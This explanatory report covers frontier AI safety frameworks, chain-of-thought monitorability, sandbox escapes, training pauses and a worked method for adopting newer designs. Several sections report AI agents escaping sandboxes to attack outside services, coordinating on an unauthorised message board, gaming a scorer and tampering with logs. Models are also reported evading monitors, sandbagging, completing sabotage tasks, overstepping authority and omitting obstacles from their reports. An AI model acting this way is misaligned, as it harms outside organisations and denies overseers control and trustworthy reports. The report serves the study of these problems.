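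Allowing for expected progress gives developers a kind of margin. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place, so a developer that waits for them will always be late. Forecasts can give an earlier warning but are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic had METR leave out its forecasts for future models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and promised a further report.

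Under the 2023 policy, a company in this position would have had to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' tendencies, and a red team that finds weaknesses better than the outsiders it pays to report them. If it redacts important parts of a risk report on such models, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version. None of this requires a pause, but Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since postponed training its next model until January to meet a higher safety standard.

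### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for a model's abilities. An ability is High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model with a High ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with a Critical ability needs sufficient safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

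This distinction is sensible because a very dangerous model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, for example if somebody steals it or it breaks out of a test. But a developer that has to protect a model during training needs to recognise the danger before the model is finished, so it needs a larger margin than a developer that only has to be ready by the release date.

The framework is less clear about how good the safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it sets no level of assurance for the safeguards. The critique also says OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI can also change its rules in response to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Before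 the 2025 revision, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above medium risk.

Google DeepMind comes closest to setting an explicit warning level. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels and sets a lower alert threshold for each round of tests. The gap between the two should be wide enough that a model below the alert threshold in one round does not reach the critical level before the next. In the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

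| Framework | What triggers stronger safeguards | Margin below the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A score at the warning level | A sixfold increase in effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2026 | An ability or a pace of progress, described mostly in words | No fixed size, but for AI research, expected progress counts as well as observed progress |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High ability before release, Critical ability during development | No fixed size, but OpenAI may act when it can't rule the ability out |
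| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level | A lower alert threshold |

All the frameworks let the developer decide whether its model has crossed a threshold. They differ most in what happens when a competitor is less careful. Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded other companies' models from the baseline for judging risk, so that the company couldn't use one dangerous model on the market to justify another. Its current policy lets the company consider competitors, but requires approval from its board and an independent trust if they are a major part of its argument.

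### When the test reaches its ceiling

A developer can measure its distance from a threshold only if the test can still produce a higher score. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

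Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards before its models reach a horizon of 40 hours, and sets the warning level at 30. A model with a result of "at least 16 hours" could have a horizon of 17 hours, well below the warning level, or 50 hours, already past the point where it needs the safeguards. The developer needs harder tasks to find out, but a task that takes a skilled person a week is expensive to write and to try out on people. Running the same tasks more often wouldn't help, and neither would larger allowances, because the developer has no score to add them to.

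Developers can use other evidence, such as surveys of their own researchers, but this depends more on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". For this reason, it had already promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It now published the report for Opus 4.6.

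### Precautionary classification

If testing leaves it unclear whether a model is dangerous, the developer still has to decide which safeguards to use. Precautionary classification means treating the model as dangerous because the danger can't be ruled out. In the example at the start of this section, the model scored 45, but a cautious developer would classify it as dangerous because its upper estimate is 73.

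OpenAI has done this several times:

- In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can operate a computer, as High in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice to cause severe biological harm.
- In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.
- On 7 August 2026, it announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from internal tests over the previous few days and the assessments of experts.
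- On 1 September 2026, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level and limited access to the model's full cyber abilities.

Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards to prevent it from helping people with weapons, although the company had not established that the model needed them.

The Astra case supports the practice. OpenAI announced its doubts more than three weeks before it settled the classification. If it had waited for certainty, it would have spent that time working on a Critical model under weaker controls. But a single case doesn't show how often such precautions are unnecessary, and that is hard to find out afterwards, because a model that causes no harm may have been harmless or may have had good safeguards.

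A false alarm does fairly little harm with filters that need little compute, such as Anthropic's newest ones. It does more harm at OpenAI's Critical level, because there it restricts the company's own research as well as its customers.

The main weakness is that "cannot rule out" has no agreed meaning. One company might use it when a single expert has doubts, and another only when most experts expect danger. As models reach the top scores on more tests, developers might become unable to rule out danger in any new model. The classification would no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones, and the developer would need to show that its safeguards are good enough for a model that really is dangerous.

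### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union explicitly asks for safety margins. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. Developers that don't sign the code must show compliance another way. The strictest part of the code covers models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones.

Measure 4.1 of the code deals with deciding whether a risk is acceptable. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises it. A developer must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its models haven't reached yet, and apply them with a suitable safety margin. The margin has to account for three kinds of uncertainty:

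- The source of the risk may change, for example because a model gains new abilities after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers drew out too little of the model's ability.
- The safeguards may work less well than expected, for example because users find a way around them.

Later improvement and weak elicitation correspond to the first two allowances in the illustrative example. That example concerned only what the model can do, so it doesn't cover the third kind of uncertainty. A developer may know a model's abilities perfectly and still misjudge how well the filter works. Suppose the developer estimates that one attack in 1,000 gets past the filter, but attackers soon learn a method that works once in 20 attempts. The risk is then 50 times as high, even though the model hasn't changed.

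The code sets no numerical margin. Each developer proposes its own and must justify it. This makes sense while nobody knows the right number, and a single number would hardly suit both a biology test and a measure of sabotage. But two companies with the same evidence could choose very different margins and both claim to comply.

Measure 7.2 makes these choices easier to challenge. Before release, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and gives details of the safety margins. The report must also describe the conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold, much like an operating envelope. For example, a company might write that its conclusion assumes no user can retrain the model. If it later offers retraining to customers, it has to repeat the assessment. The code also requires lighter tests at set points between full assessments,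 which the developer can tie to time, computing, new tools or wider access.

Developers get some relief from these duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Under Appendix 2, the developer needs a reference model that it knows well and whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm, must not score higher on relevant benchmarks beyond a negligible error, and must have no known differences that would increase the risk. These conditions are stricter than a general claim of similarity, but as with medical devices, small differences could still add up over a long chain of comparisons. Also, if the old model already has the top score on a benchmark, an improved model would look the same as the old one.

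The code is stricter than some company policies about when a developer may proceed. Measure 4.2 allows it only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, the developer must restrict the model, withdraw it or improve the safeguards. Anthropic's current policy leaves room to proceed when the risk across the industry is high, if the company's own contribution to it is relatively small. Anthropic says it will use separate documents to handle legal duties that go beyond the policy. OpenAI (2026) similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU code and Californian law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Readers may therefore have to compare several documents to learn what margin a company keeps.

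The rules for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, inspect models and order their withdrawal. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. How much "suitable" requires will depend on enforcement, because developers can keep their safety margins as small as they like if no official questions them.

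### American laws and proposals

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must explain which thresholds the company uses, how it tests for them and what it does about the results. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how far below them a company should act. But a developer that publishes a warning level has to respect it, so the law can make a voluntary margin binding. Unfortunately, this means a company that sets a precise margin can break its own rule more easily than one that promises only "appropriate" caution. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies largely on frameworks that companies write themselves.

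In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. An auditor could check whether a company kept the margin it had promised, but would have little to check if the company had promised no particular margin.

Mathur reports that Amodei has proposed more demanding rules, under which companies would have to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model independently, and regulators could block its release, or even its training, if they judged the risk unacceptable. The developer would still estimate the safety margin, but regulators would decide whether it was large enough.

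## What has happened when AI developers chose between tested and newer practices?

In 2026 OpenAI released a model with a cheaper design that does not write out all of its reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested models in environments that were less isolated than the companies had assumed, and later delayed training or releases to strengthen their safeguards. In each case, the more cautious practice meant spending more time or money, or accepting lower performance.

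### Readable reasoning

A reasoning model rereads its chain of thought as it works on the next step, and a person or a second model can read it too. If an agent asked to fix a failing program writes that it will delete the failing test instead, a monitor can stop it before it acts. The chain of thought also helps people investigate accidents. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened in OpenAI's most serious incident of the year.

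No model writes down all of its calculations. Between one fragment of text and the next, they exist only as long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer of the network, and people can't read these numbers. Writing down a step loses information because the result has to be put into words, and the whole network has to run again for every fragment.

A developer can save some of this effort by letting the model reason in numbers for longer. In December 2024, Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, described a method called Coconut, in which a small language model feeds its numerical state back into itself instead of writing out its reasoning. Coconut did better than written reasoning on logic puzzles that required a search, and took far fewer steps, but it did worse on school maths problems. The researchers suggested that a numerical state can keep several possible next steps open at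 once, while a sentence commits the model to one.

OpenAI used a related method called recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra. An ordinary network passes its numbers through each layer once before it writes a fragment of text, while a network with recurrent depth passes them through the same group of layers several times. For example, a 60-layer model that runs 20 of its layers four times does the work of 120 layers with no more adjustable numbers. Kahn mentions studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

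The year before, in July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes had warned about this kind of trade in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that readable reasoning was valuable but "fragile", since new training methods or architectures could easily destroy it. They recommended that developers measure how well monitors can read each new model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to build and train the next model. Gizmodo notes that the co-authors included several OpenAI researchers, among them the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

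Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded to the first reports about Astra by saying that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. That overstates how firm the line was, because the 2025 paper asked developers to weigh the loss of readability, not to rule it out. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the use of recurrent depth so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible.

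Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that even if OpenAI goes no further, other companies might, and called for an industry standard with technical specifications. A specification could, for example, limit how many layers of calculation a model may do between written fragments. Without such a limit, each developer can add a little more unwritten reasoning than the previous one and still call its model legible.

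### Does the text show the real reasoning?

A readable chain of thought is useful only if it reflects what the model is doing. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint about the answer and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases.

Newer models may explain their reasoning less reliably. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), people familiar with unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that some of these models leave out details, or give explanations that convince a monitor but don't match their real reasoning. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't test the models.

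The main reply is that a model can keep a short thought out of its text more easily than a long one. A person can add two small numbers in their head, but most people need paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers. Similarly, a model probably has to write down part of a complicated plan, even one it would otherwise hide. Monitoring should therefore work best against long and difficult schemes, which are often the most dangerous. Recurrent depth weakens this argument because it lets a model do more reasoning before it has to write anything down.

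### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI uses the word monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In December 2025, its researchers reported that monitors caught much more when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. They also found that a developer can make more of the reasoning readable by using a smaller model that thinks for longer, and still get answers of similar quality. The smaller model needs more computing for each answer, and the researchers called this extra computing a monitorability tax.

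By contrast, Astra's system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly harder to monitor than OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

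In the same document, OpenAI reported that Astra was better behaved than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But the number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model. Suppose Sol seriously misbehaved in 20 cases, and the monitor flagged 18 of them (90%) and missed 2. The table shows two ways Astra could then get 9 flags.

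| Share of cases the monitor catches | Flags | Actual cases | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 45% | 9 | 20 | 11 |

The real drop in monitorability may be much smaller than this, and a monitor that also sees the model's actions doesn't depend entirely on the chain of thought. Astra also respected limits better than Sol in other tests. Still, a developer can't assume that fewer flags mean less misbehavior when the model has also become harder to monitor.

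It is also unclear how much of the decline came from recurrent depth. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and a more capable model may need to write less. OpenAI could find out by training two smaller models that differ only in whether they use recurrent depth. Comparing Astra and Sol can't isolate the effect, because the two models differ in many other ways.

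The decline continued with the next release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and shows more signs of recognising evaluations. He expects this kind of monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both the reasoning and the actions. Two releases in a row have now been harder to monitor than the one before. Comparing a model only with its predecessor doesn't prevent a slow decline, as with the chain of hip implants that each resembled the last.

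### Test environments that weren't isolated

Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep mistakes away from real systems. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills got out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies the risks of AI. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, had been using an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary, they spent days trying to trick the program that scored the test,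 and tried to tamper with its logs.

OpenAI had relied heavily on the sandboxes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on models in use inside the company and on the largest training runs, and did not cover every workload in which a model could use tools. A hole in the sandbox could go unnoticed in the workloads that were not monitored. OpenAI now says the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

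A second escape followed in September, after OpenAI had spent weeks tightening its security. A research model exploited a configuration error during a training run and gained limited internet access. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* also mentions that OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government website. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

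Like OpenAI, Anthropic had this problem. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* mentions reports of misbehaviour by Google's models as well.

| Case | What the developer relied on | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | A separate sandbox for each agent | Monitoring of every workload with tools |
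| OpenAI, September | Network settings | A second barrier in case a setting was wrong |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | The configuration of the tests | A check, before each test, that the model couldn't reach real systems |

None of these missing practices is new or specific to AI. Engineers have long known to use more than one barrier and to check a safety device before relying on it. The failures therefore don't show that conservative methods are unsuitable for containing AI.

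Developers still know less about why the models behaved as they did. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident should establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators should then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower first report sooner. Aviation investigators similarly publish a preliminary report on the facts and a later one on the causes.

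### Training without the internet

After the September escape, OpenAI stopped giving frontier models access to the live internet during training. The models now work in what the company calls an "offline world", a large collection of stored web pages that they can search without affecting anyone's systems. One reason for treating training differently from ordinary use, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, is that a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

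OpenAI tested the new barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, much as engineers put a proof load on a finished bridge. The models found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used compression program from outside OpenAI. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws in its own systems before resuming training. Unlike a bridge, which will carry much the same traffic next year, the barriers will have to hold against models that are better at finding holes, so OpenAI has to repeat the test with each stronger model.

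In October, outside testers METR and Redwood also reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

The offline world was a compromise between allowing live internet access and physically separating data centres from all outside networks. Adler doubts that physical separation would be worthwhile, because research teams would have to work at data centres around the world. OpenAI's version is less inconvenient, and the company says that neither training nor most testing needs the live internet. If so, allowing access had saved OpenAI some engineering work while putting other people at considerable risk.

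Offline training has a drawback for testing, because a collection of stored pages differs from the live web. A model may detect that the collection is artificial, or behave differently when it first uses real websites. OpenAI plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company hasn't explained what those safeguards would be.

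### Pauses and withheld releases

In the months after the July attack, both companies held work back:

| When | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind | Still on hold on 18 August |
| September | OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | From 20 September to 1 October |
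| September | GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, with GPT-6.2 following on 17 November |
| Autumn | Anthropic's pre-training of new frontier models | Six weeks |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This stage comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Anthropic said it had decided on its delay independently of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It also suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

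OpenAI used its August pause to rebuild the environments in which its models run code. OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first and left many other workloads waiting. It also extended its monitoring to all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how this works:

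1. A cheap classifier checks the model's internal activity at every fragment of text.
2. It passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which need more computing and look at the whole sequence of events.
3. If a serious alert comes up, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false.
4. If they can't, they are expected to pause the affected work.

The last step puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

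It is hard to know what the pauses achieved, because nobody can see what would have happened without them. The August pause didn't prevent the September escape, but there might have been more escapes, or worse ones, without it. There is better evidence that the September pause did more than delay training, because OpenAI found and fixed real flaws before resuming, though those flaws might never have caused an accident.

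OpenAI also held back products. In September it released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers first, and kept the model's full hacking abilities from nearly all of them because it had classified those abilities as Critical. At the end of the month it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The new version was more persistent at completing tasks, which is useful when the obstacle is a software bug, but a persistent agent may also look for a way around limits on its permissions.

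Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes two more specific complaints about GPT-6.1: it was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1, and just before Anthropic's stock market debut. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This problem is close to one of the reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be much better at this than GPT-6.1, but without a published minimum standard, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved enough or the standard changed.

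### Robinson on working culture

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 product launches. The Straits Times article *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* summarises his essay in The Atlantic, in which he blames the incidents on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". He thinks people will always make mistakes, so AI companies need careful planning and several layers of safeguards, as in aviation and nuclear power, to keep an ordinary mistake from becoming a disaster. He also criticises the industry for not having properly defined alignment, let alone achieved it.

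The incidents fit his diagnosis fairly well. Two of the three cases in the table involved a wrong configuration, a small error of the kind a second barrier is meant to catch. A slower company would make such errors too, as the damaged reactor lid at Davis-Besse shows, so his argument for layers is stronger than his argument about speed. But speed makes the layers harder to maintain, because staff must recheck them whenever the models or systems change.

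OpenAI has since adopted much of what he asks for, at least in writing. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers, with a safety review before each new stage. During research, when the company is less certain of the model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring, and later it relies more on alignment and product controls.

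### Safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that the evidence can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

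The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describe the main proposals:

- Developers would check the training tasks for loopholes and penalise models that exploit them.
- They would measure how often a model recognises a test, and stop if the figure passed a set limit.
- Automated graders would not see the model's chain of thought.
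- Developers would keep records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- Several senior managers would review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run.
- A run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert in time.

The rule about graders protects readable reasoning. If a grader saw the text and gave low scores for suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Developers who follow the rule give up a source of training information to keep the text more honest. The unalterable records are a response to the agents' attempts to tamper with logs in July.

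The veto is a weaker safeguard than it seems because the reviewers would be colleagues with the same documents and the same launch date, so their mistakes would often coincide. If each of three reviewers missed a serious problem one time in ten, all three would miss it only once in a thousand if their mistakes were independent, but more often if they tended to make the same mistakes. An outside reviewer with a veto would add more independence than another manager. However, OpenAI proposes holding the managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety in their performance reviews, which would give them a personal reason to look for problems.

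OpenAI's proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so it leaves out the early design decisions that Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to include. A developer chooses an architecture such as recurrent depth before pre-training, but the proposal wouldn't require a safety case until later. Reviewers could still object then, but the company would already have paid for the pre-training.

### Arguments against slowing down

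President Trump firmly opposes government regulation of AI and has called the claim that AI is dangerous a "hoax". Better arguments against a slowdown accept that the danger is real.

One argument against delaying a release is that a newer model can be safer than the one it replaces. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than Sol and is less likely to do something destructive on a user's computer. Delaying Astra would have left customers with Sol's weaker protections for longer. This argument holds only for releases whose tests show an improvement, so it doesn't apply to one like GPT-6.1.

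Delay also postpones benefits. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, with help from a research version of Claude, and that specialists in computer-checked proofs verified it. A company that stopped training would give up the results its next model might have produced, without ever knowing what they were.

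A third argument concerns competitors. OpenAI says that pausing put it at a disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. If they don't, a pause may mainly help the least careful companies, as in the race model. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the danger either, as Anthropic told Axios. The July attack, for example, came from agents in an internal test.

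Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed about whether to keep training new models, according to Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions. Some researchers wanted to stop, others thought they could solve the safety problems, and some staff feared that managers would put commercial interests first. Neither company has announced a general halt.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed shared standards to get around the competitive problem. The standards would cap how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and the cap would rise as safety methods improve. Before a model passed each set level, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first level, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model.

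The levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki acknowledges that companies can't easily compare their perplexity figures, and that the measure doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without appearing to approach the limit. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

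## How should a developer decide whether to adopt a newer design?

A developer who finds a cheaper or faster method has to weigh a saving that starts at once against failures that may never happen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) considers openness about release decisions particularly important for frontier models, because their effects are so uncertain. Outsiders can check a decision more easily if the developer works through it in a fixed order:

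1. State the worst credible harm and whether anyone can reverse it. A company can often make good a wrong payment, but it can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.
2. List everything that differs from the tested design, including the model around it, the tools it can use and the people who use it.
3. Check whether the old record still applies after those changes.
4. Work out the highest failure rate that the newer design's own record allows.
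5. Compare the full costs of both designs, including failures, testing and the work of switching.
6. Limit how much the newer design can do while evidence grows, and decide in advance what would justify expanding its use or going back.

The harm comes first because it determines how much evidence the later steps need. Developers may be tempted to skip the third step because a long record looks impressive even when conditions have changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculated that, for self-driving cars, experience from the old conditions may replace only a little testing in the new ones.

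### A worked example

Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays invoices, and a second model checks each payment for fraud before the money leaves. The current checker has handled 10 million payments without a serious failure. A newer checker costs $0.02 less per payment and has handled 100,000, also without a serious failure. The bank blocks any payment above $10,000, so the company assumes a failure costs $10,000. It can survive that loss, and nothing else about the agent or its customers has changed.

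After *n* uses without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The company can also use an average estimate, which is about 0.5/*n* under the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption for someone who knows almost nothing about the rate.

| | Current checker | Newer checker |
|---|---|---|
| Payments without serious failure | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Loss per payment at the 95% bound | $0.003 | $0.30 |
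| Loss per payment on the average estimate | $0.0005 | $0.05 |

The newer checker saves $0.02 per payment, so it is worth adopting once its expected loss is no more than $0.02 above that of the current one. On the 95% bound, this means:

10,000 × 3/*n* = 0.02 + 0.003, which gives *n* ≈ 1.3 million

On the average estimate, it means:

10,000 × 0.5/*n* = 0.02 + 0.0005, which gives *n* ≈ 240,000

The newer checker has checked only 100,000 payments, so it fails both tests. Between 240,000 and 1.3 million payments, the decision depends on how cautious the company wants to be. The average suits a loss the company bears itself and could survive many times over. The bound is better if a failure could ruin the company or hurt other people.

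Both rules depend on assumptions, so they are less objective than they look. If the company starts by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely, the average is about 1/*n*, which doubles the 240,000 to about 480,000. If it assumes that the current checker never fails, the bound becomes stricter and requires 1.5 million trials of the newer one.

The cautious rule will also reject some good designs. Suppose the newer checker really fails once in a million payments. Its failures then cost $0.01 per payment and it saves $0.02, so the company should adopt it. But it has only a 27% chance of getting through 1.3 million payments without a failure.

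### What would break the calculation?

The table shows how the number of trials changes with some of the assumptions, using the 95% bound.

| Assumption | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 1.3 million |
| The newer checker fails once during the trials | 2 million |
| Half of all failures go unnoticed, with both checkers | 2.3 million |
| Each failure costs $500,000 | 8.8 million |

The last row could easily apply to fraud. A criminal who finds a wording that gets past the checker will use it again, and fifty payments of $10,000 add up to $500,000. As the cost of a failure rises, the saving of $0.02 matters less, and the newer checker needs a record almost as long as the current one's.

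The failure bound also requires independent, representative trials, and 100,000 nearly identical invoices from a few large customers would not qualify. The calculation assumes that the agent stays the same, but a new version might write payment requests that neither checker has seen. The calculation also treats all losses as money. If a failure could kill someone, the company would have to ask whether the current checker is safe enough before comparing it with a cheaper one.

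### The Simplex architecture

Engineers can use an unproven design if a trusted one can take over in time. The Simplex architecture does this by combining a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which of them is in control. According to Crenshaw (2008), the computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them during operation.

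Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe an example from the F-16 fighter jet. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System treats the human pilot as the unverified controller and works as follows:

1. The pilot flies the aircraft normally.
2. A computer calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at that moment.
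3. The computer compares this path with a digital map of the ground, plus a buffer.
4. If the path would enter the buffer, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up.
5. As soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the ground, the system gives control back to the pilot.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio. The system pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

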